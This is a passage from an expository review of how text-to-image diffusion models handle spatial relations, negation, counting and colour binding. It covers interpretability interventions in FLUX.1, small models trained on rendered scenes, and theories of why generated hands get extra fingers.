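A model that only associated words with visual features, ignoring word order, would get the positions and the colours each right about half the time. It would do far worse with "without", nearly always drawing the collar because the prompt contains the word "collar".

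### What people accepted as a match

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported that a colour or other property in a prompt generally appeared somewhere in the image, but not always on the right object. Their analysis was informal. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) followed with a systematic experiment on relations.

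They chose 15 relations that psychologists and linguists study. Eight were physical, such as *in*, *under* and *tied to*, and seven involved an agent, such as *pushing* and *helping*. For each relation they drew five pairs, mostly at random, from a list of 12 objects and characters. This gave 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife", and DALL-E 2 made 18 images for each. Then 169 people each looked at the images for ten prompts and selected every image that matched the prompt. On average, they selected 22% of the images.

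Two years later, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) tested DALL-E 3 in the same way with 178 people. It left out relations between agents, because people will accept the same picture of a robot and a human holding hands as both "helping" and "hindering". It added numbers and a simple kind of negation, such as "something that is not a snail". In the number prompts, acceptance fell from about 75% for one object to 9% for six.

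| System | Prompts | Images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | Relations with an agent | 28% |
| DALL-E 2 | Physical relations | 17% |
| DALL-E 3 | Physical relations | 45% |
| DALL-E 3 | "Not a snail", as written | 12% |
| DALL-E 3 | "Not a snail", rewritten by GPT-4 | 41% |
| LLM-grounded diffusion | Physical relations | 29% |

The two rows on negation differ because DALL-E 3 normally passes a prompt to a language model, which rewrites it. About 13% of the rewritten prompts replaced the unwanted object with a different one, and those probably worked almost every time. Most of the others kept the unwanted word and added alternatives, and the image often contained everything named. Conwell and colleagues report that when they told the system to use the prompt as written, the images invariably showed the unwanted object, so some of the 12% must come from lenient or careless judgments.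 The request is also odd, since "something that is not a snail" doesn't say what to draw.

Conwell and Ullman doubted that the successes on relations were evidence of anything more than habit, because success depended so much on the objects. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The later study looked for the same effect in DALL-E 3 by checking how common each prompt's wording was in Google Books. Prompts with more common wording tended to produce better images, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.63, because there were only 35 prompts, and frequency in books is a rough stand-in for frequency in training pictures.

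Reversing a prompt, from "a tiger chasing a rabbit" to "a rabbit chasing a tiger", is a cleaner test, because a model that ignored word order couldn't score well on both versions. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave DALL-E 3 the prompts from 2022, reworded in places to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. Average acceptance for *on*, *in* and *near* was above 80%, against less than 40% for DALL-E 2. They then reversed 30 of the prompts. Acceptance fell clearly for *on*, *in* and *chasing*, but hardly at all for *near* and *touching*, where the reversed prompt means the same thing.

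Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of scenes such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, but their measurement supports this only weakly. They had GPT-3 estimate how probable each prompt was as a sentence. The correlation between this estimate and acceptance was 0.09, so plausibility in this sense accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", also did badly in most combinations.

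The last row of the table is relevant to the idea that layout causes these failures. In LLM-grounded diffusion, GPT-4 turns the prompt into a plan with one box per object, and a version of Stable Diffusion fills in the boxes. Supplied layouts helped greatly with counting, but here the result was worse than DALL-E 3's. For "a blanket covering a potato", GPT-4 drew a small potato box inside a large blanket box, which would also fit a potato lying on a blanket. A flat plan can therefore leave out what a relation specifies. People accepted 14% of the images for *covering*, compared with 54% of DALL-E 3's. The systems also use different image models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about layouts in general.

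### Word order in the text encoder

A denoiser can't use a distinction that the text encoder has discarded, and CLIP has long been the encoder most suspected of discarding them. CLIP is trained to match each picture with the right caption among many others. If the picture shows a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the caption, since the other captions are mostly about other things, so word order seldom matters. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues found that CLIP and similar models were often poor at choosing between a correct caption and the same words rearranged.

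Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh qualified this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). A simple classifier could recover which colour belonged to which object from CLIP's text vector alone, and also from its image vector alone. The link disappeared only when CLIP compared the two vectors. Stable Diffusion's denoiser never makes that comparison. It receives the text vectors, one for each token, and learns its own way of using them, so CLIP's poor performance at matching captions to images is weak evidence that the denoiser lacks the information.

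Jeong, Uselis and colleagues tested the denoiser on the same kind of choice by using three versions of Stable Diffusion as classifiers on ten datasets of compositional tasks. Success depended on how closely the test pictures resembled the model's own output and on how much weight each noise level received. A denoiser that received only a bag of words couldn't succeed at such tasks under any conditions, so at least some of the prompt's structure reaches the denoiser.

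*Diffusion Lens* gives a picture of how the structure forms inside the encoder. The method takes the token vectors from an intermediate layer, passes them through the encoder's final normalisation, and has the image model draw from them as if they were the finished encoding:

$$I=\text{Diff}\big(\text{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $I$ is the resulting image. The study applied this to every fourth layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. People and GPT-4V then answered questions about what each image showed.

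In T5, a single object such as "a dog" appeared between layers 4 and 16. A coloured object took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colours took until layers 20 to 24, close to the end. Objects and colours appeared before they were combined correctly. For a prompt with a blue rocket and a raccoon, both objects and both colours were present in the middle layers, but the rocket turned blue only at the last layer. "A cake on a cloud" first gave a cake with a cloud as decoration, then a cake with clouds for frosting, and finally a cake on a cloud.

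The two encoders also built up prompts with two nouns in different orders. CLIP tended to start with the noun that came first in the prompt, whatever its grammatical role, while T5 more often started with the noun that the other depends on grammatically. This fits the idea that training on text alone makes an encoder more sensitive to syntax, although the encoders differ in other ways.

These images are limited evidence for two reasons. The main results include only prompts that the full model drew correctly, so they don't show where an encoder fails. Also, because the denoiser learned to use final-layer vectors, an earlier layer might already contain "on" in a form that the denoiser can't use. The relation would then seem to appear in a later layer than it does.

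### A circuit for "above" and "left of"

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models to see how a denoiser uses a spatial relation. Each image showed two shapes on a grey background, with a prompt such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". There were three shapes, two colours and eight relations. The models all used ordinary cross-attention but differed in their text vectors. One used vectors from T5. Another used a fixed random vector for each word, plus a code for the word's place in the sentence. A third used the random vectors without the place codes, so its input was a bag of words.

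| Text vectors | Colours on the right shapes | Relation correct | Relation correct with "the" added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, with word order | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Random, without word order | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 82% | 81% | 50% |

The middle row shows the results of pure association. That model drew the right shapes 86% of the time. In about half of those cases it also put the colours on the right shapes, and in about half of that smaller group it also got the relation right, as expected if it guessed each at random. Binding and relations are separate problems here, and a model needs word order to solve either.

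The top row shows that a denoiser can learn relations without a pretrained encoder. It relies mainly on two attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel with others in the same layer. A head in layer 2 compares each patch's position with the relation word. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the image and fades towards the bottom, which marks the area for the first object. A head in layer 4 then connects the marked patches to the word for that object's shape. The relation head is active from the first step, when the image is still noise, and the shape head becomes active a few steps later.

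Interventions support this account. When Wang and colleagues blocked the relation head from reading the relation words, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking the shape head from reading the shape words lowered accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads in the same way had little effect. Adding the relation head's output to bare position codes, with no image present, was enough to make the marked positions attend to "square".

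The T5 model works differently. Hiding the relation words from the denoiser made hardly any difference, but hiding the second shape word cut accuracy on shapes, colours and relations by 50%. T5 lets every word take in information from the rest of the sentence, so by the time the denoiser receives "circle", its vector already includes the relation. The researchers could approximate that vector as a sum:

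$$V^*_{\text{shape 2}}\approx V_{\text{shape 2}}+V_{\text{colour 2}}+V_{\text{shape 1}}+V_{\text{relation}}$$

The relation accounted for about 12% of the variance in T5's vector and 21% after the denoiser's first processing step, so the denoiser amplifies it. To test the formula, the researchers took a prompt with "to the lower left of", subtracted the vector for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector, and added three times the vector for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

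This shortcut is fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the T5 model's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, although the colours stayed on the right shapes. Across all eight relations, the horizontal offset between the objects should average about zero, but the first object appeared an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide. The extra word shifted the vector for "circle", and the denoiser evidently used the shift as information about position.

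The experiment complicates the view that text encoders lose relations. T5 kept the relation, and the researchers found a comparable mechanism in a model trained on CLIP's vectors. The problem arose because the encoder had stored the relation in a noun, where unrelated words could disturb it. Large models train on millions of differently worded captions, so an extra "the" should affect them far less. In PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that handles relations badly, only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. The relation was present in both the relation word and the nouns in this model.

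The results also count against a stronger claim in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of negation, counting and spatial relations. It concludes that current architectures are fundamentally mismatched to the discrete logic that composition requires. These small models use a current architecture, and they learned eight relations well. But they had only two objects to place, and the main failure the survey reports is that performance collapses when a prompt combines several demands.

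### Moving and recolouring objects in FLUX.1

In FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found text-stream features for "left" and "right" in layer 7. Each responds to its word regardless of which object the word describes. They then built attribution graphs for an image-stream feature that responds to red regions. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph contained the "left" feature. When they swapped the positions in the prompt, it contained the "right" feature instead. So the model connects the position word with the correct object, at least in these two prompts.

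They tested the features on 16 prompts that placed a red object on the left, with five seeds each. Multiplying "right" by 10 and "left" by −10 put the red object in the right half of 85% of the images. Multiplying only "left" by −10 did so in 39%. They also pushed both features towards the left, where the red object already was, and 97.5% of the images kept their composition. This is a good control because the features and the size of the factors were the same. The method works only within a narrow range of factors. At a factor of 3 almost nothing changed, and at 30 most images were ruined.

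Putting a red object on the right does not by itself reverse its position relative to another object. In the researchers' example, the house moved to the right, but the car stayed on the right too. The features therefore seem to control areas of the picture more directly than they control how objects are placed relative to each other. Controlling areas is enough to put something "on the left", but "a cat left of a dog" also depends on where the dog is.

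The researchers found no clear spatial features in the image stream, but the image side may not need a separate representation of position, because every patch has a fixed place in the image. A house on the left can consist of house features that are active in the patches on the left. The small models work similarly, in that the relation word marks an area and the object appears there.

Colour binding was harder to trace. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the image-stream feature for blue contained mainly text features for blue, but also a few for red, whose influence was ten to a hundred times weaker. Mazur and colleagues suspected that such stray features cause colour leakage, where one object takes the colour of another. They amplified the stray features by a factor of 30 in 16 prompts with five seeds each. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images, but the surroundings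 turned red in 62.5%.

This shows that the red features can colour the wrong object, but not that they do so in ordinary use, since amplifying any feature for red ought to make something red. At a factor of 100, the share of reddened objects was 20%, no higher than before. If the features directly controlled the cup's colour, stronger amplification should have had more effect. A better test would start from images where the cup came out red by mistake and weaken the stray features to see whether the cup turned blue.

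### White stop signs

A model can get a colour wrong even when the prompt gives a colour to only one object. FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws the object in red when asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate. In the graph for the stop sign, the words "stop sign" activate text features that raise the image-stream feature for red. The word "white" activates features that lower it, but usually not enough to change the colour.

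To weaken the habit, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the red feature by −80, either alone or together with three text features associated with red objects. They compared several ways of choosing those three features, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged the results.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
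| None | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| Red only | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 35% | 0.4% |
| Red and three that are often active with it | 77% | 2% | 22% |
| Red and three from the attribution graph | 82% | 4% | 14% |

The graph's choice wasn't significantly better than co-activation at producing the right colour, but it destroyed the object less often. The same comparison was run on two other models, with a vision-language model as the judge. Among images that had the wrong colour at first, the graph's choice corrected 82% on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 63% for co-activation, and 66% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41%.

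The requested colour was evidently available all along, because white and blue appeared once red was suppressed, even though nobody had strengthened "white" or "blue". Ruling out red doesn't by itself explain why a pomegranate turned blue. When the researchers suppressed red in "a red apple on a wooden table", the apple mostly turned green, its next most usual colour. Blue is not a usual colour for a pomegranate, so it must have come from the prompt.

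In some cases it is hard to tell whether an association is only a habit of the model or part of how it represents the object. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the associations destroyed the strawberry on all 30 seeds. Removing the associations of a baseball bat had likewise left a plain stick. If redness is part of how FLUX.1 represents a strawberry, then its concept of a strawberry doesn't meet Evans's requirement for concepts, because it doesn't combine freely with colours.

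### A room without a cat

Negation remains difficult for newer models. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired each negated prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", with a positive one, and where possible used the same seed for both. Three programs that recognise image content then rated how clearly each picture showed the lamp. The score is the difference:

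$$\text{NSI}=R^{+}-R^{-}$$

where $R^+$ is the middle one of the three ratings for the positive prompt and $R^-$ the same for the negated one. If the lamp gets 0.8 in the first picture and 0.7 in the second, the score is 0.1. Three open models (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of Qwen-Image) averaged at most 0.038 on about 152,000 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09 on much smaller sets.

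These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. The ratings averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the object, so a model that always obeyed "without" couldn't score near 1. A rating may also stay well above zero when the object is absent. The breakdown by outcome is more informative. Depending on the model, the object was clearly present under both prompts in 8–19% of pairs and only partly suppressed in another 9–25%. In most of the rest, it appeared too weakly under the positive prompt for the programs to classify the pair. Models almost never made the opposite error of drawing the object only when the prompt excluded it. Nine people checked 420 pairs, and their results agreed on the main points.

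Mazur and colleagues looked for the cause in FLUX.1[schnell] by comparing "a room with a cat" and "a room without a cat". They found a text-stream feature that responds to "empty" and "without", and connected features that respond to words such as "abandoned" and "no". They then changed features in 16 negated prompts, with five seeds each.

| Intervention | Images without a cat |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.75% |
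| Emptiness features × 30 | 12.5% |
| Cat features in the text stream × −30 | 100% |

The top two rows differ by three images out of 80, which could easily be chance. On prompts that asked for a cat, amplifying the emptiness features removed the cat from only one image in 80.

Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that this information doesn't reach the image stream. The bottom row suggests an earlier fault. When they suppressed the cat features in the text stream, every cat disappeared, so the route from text to image was working and was carrying the cat information. The text stream contained both "empty" and "cat", and nothing had weakened the cat features.

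An emptiness feature also doesn't represent "without a cat", because it doesn't specify what is missing. "An empty room with a cat" might well activate the same features. To follow the prompt, the model has to link "without" to "cat", so the failure may be one of binding. FLUX.1 does appear to have features that can keep an animal out of a picture, since its "dog" feature lowers the cat feature's value, but "without" doesn't seem to activate anything similar.

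The conclusion could still be right if the link exists in the text stream in a form that the researchers' dictionary of features doesn't capture. For example, T5 might give "cat" a slightly different vector after "without", just as it put the relation into the shape word in the small models. One could check this by training a simple classifier to distinguish wanted from unwanted objects using only the text activations on the noun. If it worked on nouns absent from its training data, the text side would hold a requirement that the image side doesn't use.

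Suppressing the object's own features doesn't work for every kind of negation either. *NegT2IBench* (2026) consists of prompts where every named object must appear but some attribute or relation must not hold. If a prompt asks for a cup that is not left of a plate, suppressing "cup" would work against the prompt, because the cup must still appear.

The disconnect the researchers describe fits their other example better. FLUX.1 draws round wheels when the prompt asks for "a bicycle with square wheels", even though the text-stream feature for roundness is almost inactive on that prompt. Multiplying this feature by −80 changed nothing, but that is uninformative because the feature's value was near zero and stayed small. Amplifying text-stream features for angular shapes is a more useful test, and it didn't produce square wheels. Amplifying similar features in the image stream came closest, adding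 square outlines around wheels that stayed round.

So for square wheels, unlike for the missing cat, a strong push on the text side fails to change the image. One possible reason is that the words "bicycle" and "wheels" are associated with roundness, as "stop sign" is with red, and none of the experiment's four conditions suppressed that association. Another is that the model has seen too few square wheels to be able to draw one, whatever its text stream contains. The blue pomegranate seems to have needed only the removal of a competing colour, but a square wheel also needs a new rim shape, with matching spokes and tyre. FLUX.1 drew square outlines around round wheels, which suggests that it couldn't produce that shape.

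## Small models trained on scenes with known contents

FLUX.1 may fail to draw a square wheel because its training pictures included too few of them, but outside researchers can't check this, since Black Forest Labs has not published those pictures. Public datasets don't settle such questions either, because the possible causes occur together. Captions with "ten" are rarer than captions with "two", and pictures of ten objects are also more crowded, so either fact could explain why a model draws ten objects badly. The model's architecture or text encoder could also be the cause.

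Researchers can separate these causes by training small models from scratch on pictures they rendered themselves, so they know every number, colour and combination a model has seen. They can make one number rare without changing anything else, leave out a combination, add objects, or train a U-Net and a transformer on the same pictures. They can also replace the text encoder with a simple code for the contents of the scene. Such models draw little besides coloured shapes, so their results are only hypotheses about released models until someone tests them on those models.

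### Recombining the properties of a single object

The early results were encouraging. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of one object, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Of the eight combinations, the training set contained only the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The model had to draw the other four from their codes alone.

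The model learned to generate new combinations in a regular order. After about 20 passes through the data, it correctly generated combinations one change away from a training example. The small blue triangle, two changes away, took about 40 passes. Before that, the model tended to make it red, the more common colour in training.

The last ability appeared suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of learning any one property at each step and never forgets it. The probability that it has learned all $n$ properties after $t$ steps is

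$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p=0.1$, a single property has a 65% chance of being learned after ten steps, but the chance of learning all three is only 28%. After thirty steps, the figures are 96% and 88%. The chance of learning all three stays low for longer and then catches up quickly, although the chance of learning each property never jumps suddenly.

The success depended on which combinations the training set included. In another run, the only small object in training was a blue triangle, so the model tied smallness to triangles and drew small triangles when given the code for small circles. Further training on a missing combination did not fix this, and in some runs it overwrote what the model had already learned.

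Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed this process more closely. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first, the models imitated one of the training classes. They produced small red circles if the two sizes differed more conspicuously than the two colours, and large blue circles if the colours differed more conspicuously. The models learned to combine small size with blue only later.

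Park and colleagues could get the model to draw a small blue circle by changing its internal representation of the request, even when the code for that circle did not yet work. A wrong picture is therefore weak evidence that a model can't draw the right one. Similarly, many of FLUX.1's stop signs turned white once the researchers suppressed red.

### Learning colours, directions and numbers

Scenes with several objects are harder to generate than scenes with one because they require counting and allow colours to be swapped between objects. To study these scenes, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, built MOSAIC, a generator of rendered scenes. The camera looks down from above, and no object hides another.

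| Task | Contents of each picture | What the code specifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | A sphere and a cube | One of ten colours for each |
| Spatial relation | A brown sphere and another sphere | One of ten directions from the brown sphere |
| Counting | One to ten spheres | The number |

The researchers trained a U-Net and a transformer like the one in Stable Diffusion 3, each with about 90 million parameters, on 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. They checked the results with a separate classifier that was almost perfect on the rendered scenes. In the colour task, the model receives the sphere's colour and the cube's colour as two separate tokens, so it doesn't have to work out from word order which colour belongs to which object. This makes the task easier than binding from a written prompt.

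Both architectures got colours and directions right more than 90% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset, but counting accuracy varied with dataset size. With 2,000 training pictures, it was nearly perfect, but only because almost every generated picture was a close copy of a training picture. With 10,000, it dropped sharply because the models could no longer memorise the scenes and had not yet learned to draw the right number of spheres in new arrangements. The U-Net drew one sphere correctly every time and ten spheres 44% of the time. With 100,000 pictures, its accuracy over all ten numbers reached 96%.

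In the skewed datasets, the most common number had 7.5 times as many pictures as the rarest, yet accuracy followed much the same course as when all numbers were equally common. This is evidence against rarity as the main cause of counting errors, but only within the range that Jeong and colleagues tested. Even the rarest number had 3,000 pictures in the largest dataset, and some combinations of number and object must be far rarer than that in web captions.

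Crowding had a larger effect. When the researchers put up to ten objects into the colour and direction scenes, accuracy with 10,000 pictures also fell, though less than for counting. Crowded scenes are evidently harder to learn even when the task doesn't involve counting, but this explains only part of the difficulty with counting.

The rest may come from the training loss, which has no term for the number of objects. With 10,000 pictures, the U-Net's counting accuracy peaked after about 2,000 steps and then declined, while the loss on the training pictures kept falling. By step 20,000, the model drew too few spheres, but the pictures were as sharp as before. Models with 40 million and 200 million parameters had the same problem. In this range, all twelve released models in the GeckoNum tests tended to draw too many objects, so the decline in the small models can't fully explain the released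 models' mistakes.

Jeong and colleagues looked for the same decline in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by training a small set of added weights on 1,500 captioned pictures of everyday objects. The loss fell for both counting and spatial relations. Accuracy on relations rose, but accuracy on counting fell, and other training settings gave the same result. Fine-tuning doesn't always damage counting, since the version of FLUX.1[dev] that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned usually produced the right number of objects, up to ten. Jeong and colleagues may have used too few pictures.

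### What a grid makes easier

Training on regular layouts removed most of the counting problem. The researchers divided the scene into ten sectors around a centre and put at most one object in each, varying its position slightly. The following results are from a more realistic version, which used cars on varied backgrounds, written prompts and a model of about 200 million parameters.

| Training pictures | Random positions | Grid |
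| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 99.8% |

The grid spread the objects out and also tied their positions to their number. One object always occupied sector 1, two occupied sectors 1 and 2, and so on up to ten. A model could therefore learn a separate rule for each sector, such as "fill sector 7 if the request is seven or more", without keeping track of how many objects the rest of the picture contained. So the high scores are not evidence of a concept of seven that would carry over to scattered cars.

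### Pairs missing from the training data

To test recombination, Jeong and colleagues added colour to the counting and direction tasks, so a request might be for three blue spheres. Ten colours and ten numbers form a grid of a hundred pairs, and the researchers removed whole diagonals of it from the training data. The table shows the grid with three diagonals removed (● for pairs in training, ○ for pairs held out).

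| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Purple | Orange | Cyan | Grey | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3 | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 4 | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 5 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| 6 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
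| 7 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |
| 8 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| 9 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| 10 | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |

Every row and column keeps seven pairs, so the training pictures still include every number and every colour. The researchers removed at most eight diagonals, which left two colours for each number, and kept the total number of pictures about the same.

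| Task | Accuracy on pairs in training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Typical error with half the pairs missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two colours | High with every dataset size | Falls least | A similar colour, such as red or blue for purple |
| Colour and number | Lower, improves with more data | Falls more | One sphere too many or too few |
| Colour and direction | High with every dataset size | Falls most | Directions all around the circle |

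More data raised accuracy on the held-out pairs, but accuracy fell in all three tasks as more pairs were held out. The U-Net's accuracy dropped sharply once more than half were held out. Longer training didn't help, because accuracy levelled off.

Numbers were the hardest thing to learn, but directions were the hardest to combine with colours in new ways. A model could reliably place spheres of some colours to the lower left of the brown one but fail with a colour that had never appeared there in training. On Evans's condition, such a model doesn't have a concept of that direction, however well it draws the familiar cases. Errors with number are milder, because a model that draws four or six spheres for "five" has still applied something about quantity to the new colour, if not the exact value.

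Removing whole diagonals makes this test harder than the share of missing pairs suggests. With five diagonals removed, red spheres appear in groups of two to six, but never alone or in groups of seven to ten. In the direction task, the five directions missing for red are adjacent. The models therefore had to extend a colour to a whole range of numbers or directions, and might have done better if the gaps had been scattered.

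To test whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers tried one they had trained beforehand to keep the properties distinct. It helped the U-Net only marginally. In the transformer, such an encoder and CLIP's text vectors both gave a clearer improvement, but accuracy still fell as more pairs were removed. A grid layout improved number and direction somewhat, but increased colour errors once about half the pairs were removed.

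The same decline appeared with pairs of more realistic objects, including dogs, bicycles and laptops, and the models often drew only one of the two. In this test, the first diagonal removed consists of pairs of the same kind of object, so a model prompted for two laptops must then repeat an object as well as form a new pair.

### Why the earlier models did better

The share of missing combinations can't explain the difference from the single-object experiments, because Okawa and colleagues also left out half of their combinations. Distance from the training data can't explain it either, because every held-out pair in MOSAIC is one change away from pairs in training, which was the easier case for the earlier model.

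Jeong and colleagues point instead to how the properties varied. The earlier pictures contained many shades and sizes, so the training data covered the range densely. MOSAIC's labels are ten separate values with no built-in order, so the model has to learn from the pictures that "five" falls between "four" and "six". Colour is also a property of one object, while a number or a direction describes a relation between objects. The number of objects alone is a poor explanation, because performance held up best on the two-colour task, which had two objects. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time.

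Jeong and colleagues show that learning each concept well doesn't guarantee that a model can recombine it. For Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, this means that better captions and more pictures of nine objects could improve results on familiar requests but leave unusual combinations nearly as unreliable as before. Jeong and colleagues also call the collapse a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, but their evidence is too narrow to establish that. Accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising with more data at 100,000 pictures, the main models were about a tenth the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser, and they tested no other kind of generator.

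### Hands with six fingers

Image models also make counting errors when the prompt mentions no number, most famously with fingers. One common explanation is that hands in photographs are often small or partly hidden. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clear pictures would prevent the problem by training a model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five visible fingers. The model still drew the wrong number of fingers in roughly 11% to 16% of its pictures. The table shows how the error rate varied with the sampling method, the rule that turns the denoiser's predictions into steps.

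| Sampling | Wrong number of fingers | Other defects, such as blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple solver, 25 steps | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| Simple solver, 100 steps | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| More exact solver, 50 steps | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 steps with fresh noise at each | 10.8% | 2.4% |

More computation usually gave better-looking hands but not more accurate ones. So neither hidden fingers in the training data nor coarse sampling can be the whole cause. There are two theories about what causes the remaining errors.

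### Assembling a picture from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. If a denoiser reduced its training error as far as possible on a finite set of pictures $x_i$, its best guess at the clean picture behind a noisy one, $z_t$, would be a weighted average:

$$\hat x=\sum_i W_i\,x_i,\qquad W_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

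Here $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the picture, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise. Training pictures close to the noisy one get more weight. Each denoising step moves the noisy picture closer to them, which raises their weight again, until a single training picture has all the weight. A perfect denoiser would only reproduce its training set, so anything new that a diffusion model draws comes from some imperfection in its denoiser.

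The imperfection they propose is locality. In a purely convolutional network, the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. The best prediction under these limits has the same form, with patches in place of pictures:

$$\hat x(p)=\sum_q W_q(p)\,q_0$$

The sum runs over all patches $q$ in the training set, $q_0$ is the patch's central pixel, and the weight depends on how well $q$ matches the surroundings of pixel $p$. Different parts of the picture can now converge to patches from different training pictures. When the training set is one black and one white picture and patches are three by three pixels, this procedure produces a huge number of black-and-white patterns. The only constraint is that each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it.

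This formula isn't trained. It takes only a patch size from real networks, which shrinks as the picture forms. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained convolutional networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures they produced. The typical match ($r^2$, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.89 and 0.96 across four sets of small images, and few theories of neural networks predict individual outputs so well.

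On small pictures of clothing, the trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a leg doesn't depend on how many legs the rest of the picture has. The picture can therefore end up with the wrong number of legs even though each one looks right locally.

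### Landing between two kinds of picture

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different imperfection. Training data often fall into separate groups, called modes, with nothing in between. Suppose the only possible values are 1 and 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best guess for a noisy value of 1.45 is then about 1.01, and for 1.55 it is about 1.99. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve, without such a sharp rise. If it predicts 1.4 and 1.6 instead, a value that drifts into the middle may stay there.

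The researchers tested this idea on numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3. A trained model occasionally produced values between neighbouring clusters, where the training data had none. Moving the third cluster to 4 made values in the wider gap much rarer. Adding training data in the original set-up also made stray values much rarer. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the network's predictions with exact ones, and together these results are convincing evidence for the idea in such simple data.

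The evidence for interpolation is weaker for pictures. In one training set, every picture had separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and no shape appeared twice in the same picture. A model trained on this set repeated a shape in about 5% of the pictures it generated. Aithal and colleagues argue that the repeats arise because the model interpolates between internal representations. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the activations, in which pictures with two squares lie between pictures with one square at the top and pictures with one at the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

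They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it generated some hands with six to eight fingers. Interpolation might explain this, since a blend of a hand with its thumb on the left and one with its thumb on the right could have a thumb on each side. But nobody identified the two groups of photographs that any particular six-fingered hand fell between.

The theory led to a useful detector. If a picture is stuck between groups, the denoiser's prediction of the final image should keep changing late in the process. Discarding the pictures whose predictions changed most removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the good ones. This measurement shows only that the predictions are unstable, which could have other causes. It doesn't establish that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate, as the paper's section title claims.

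### Models with global attention

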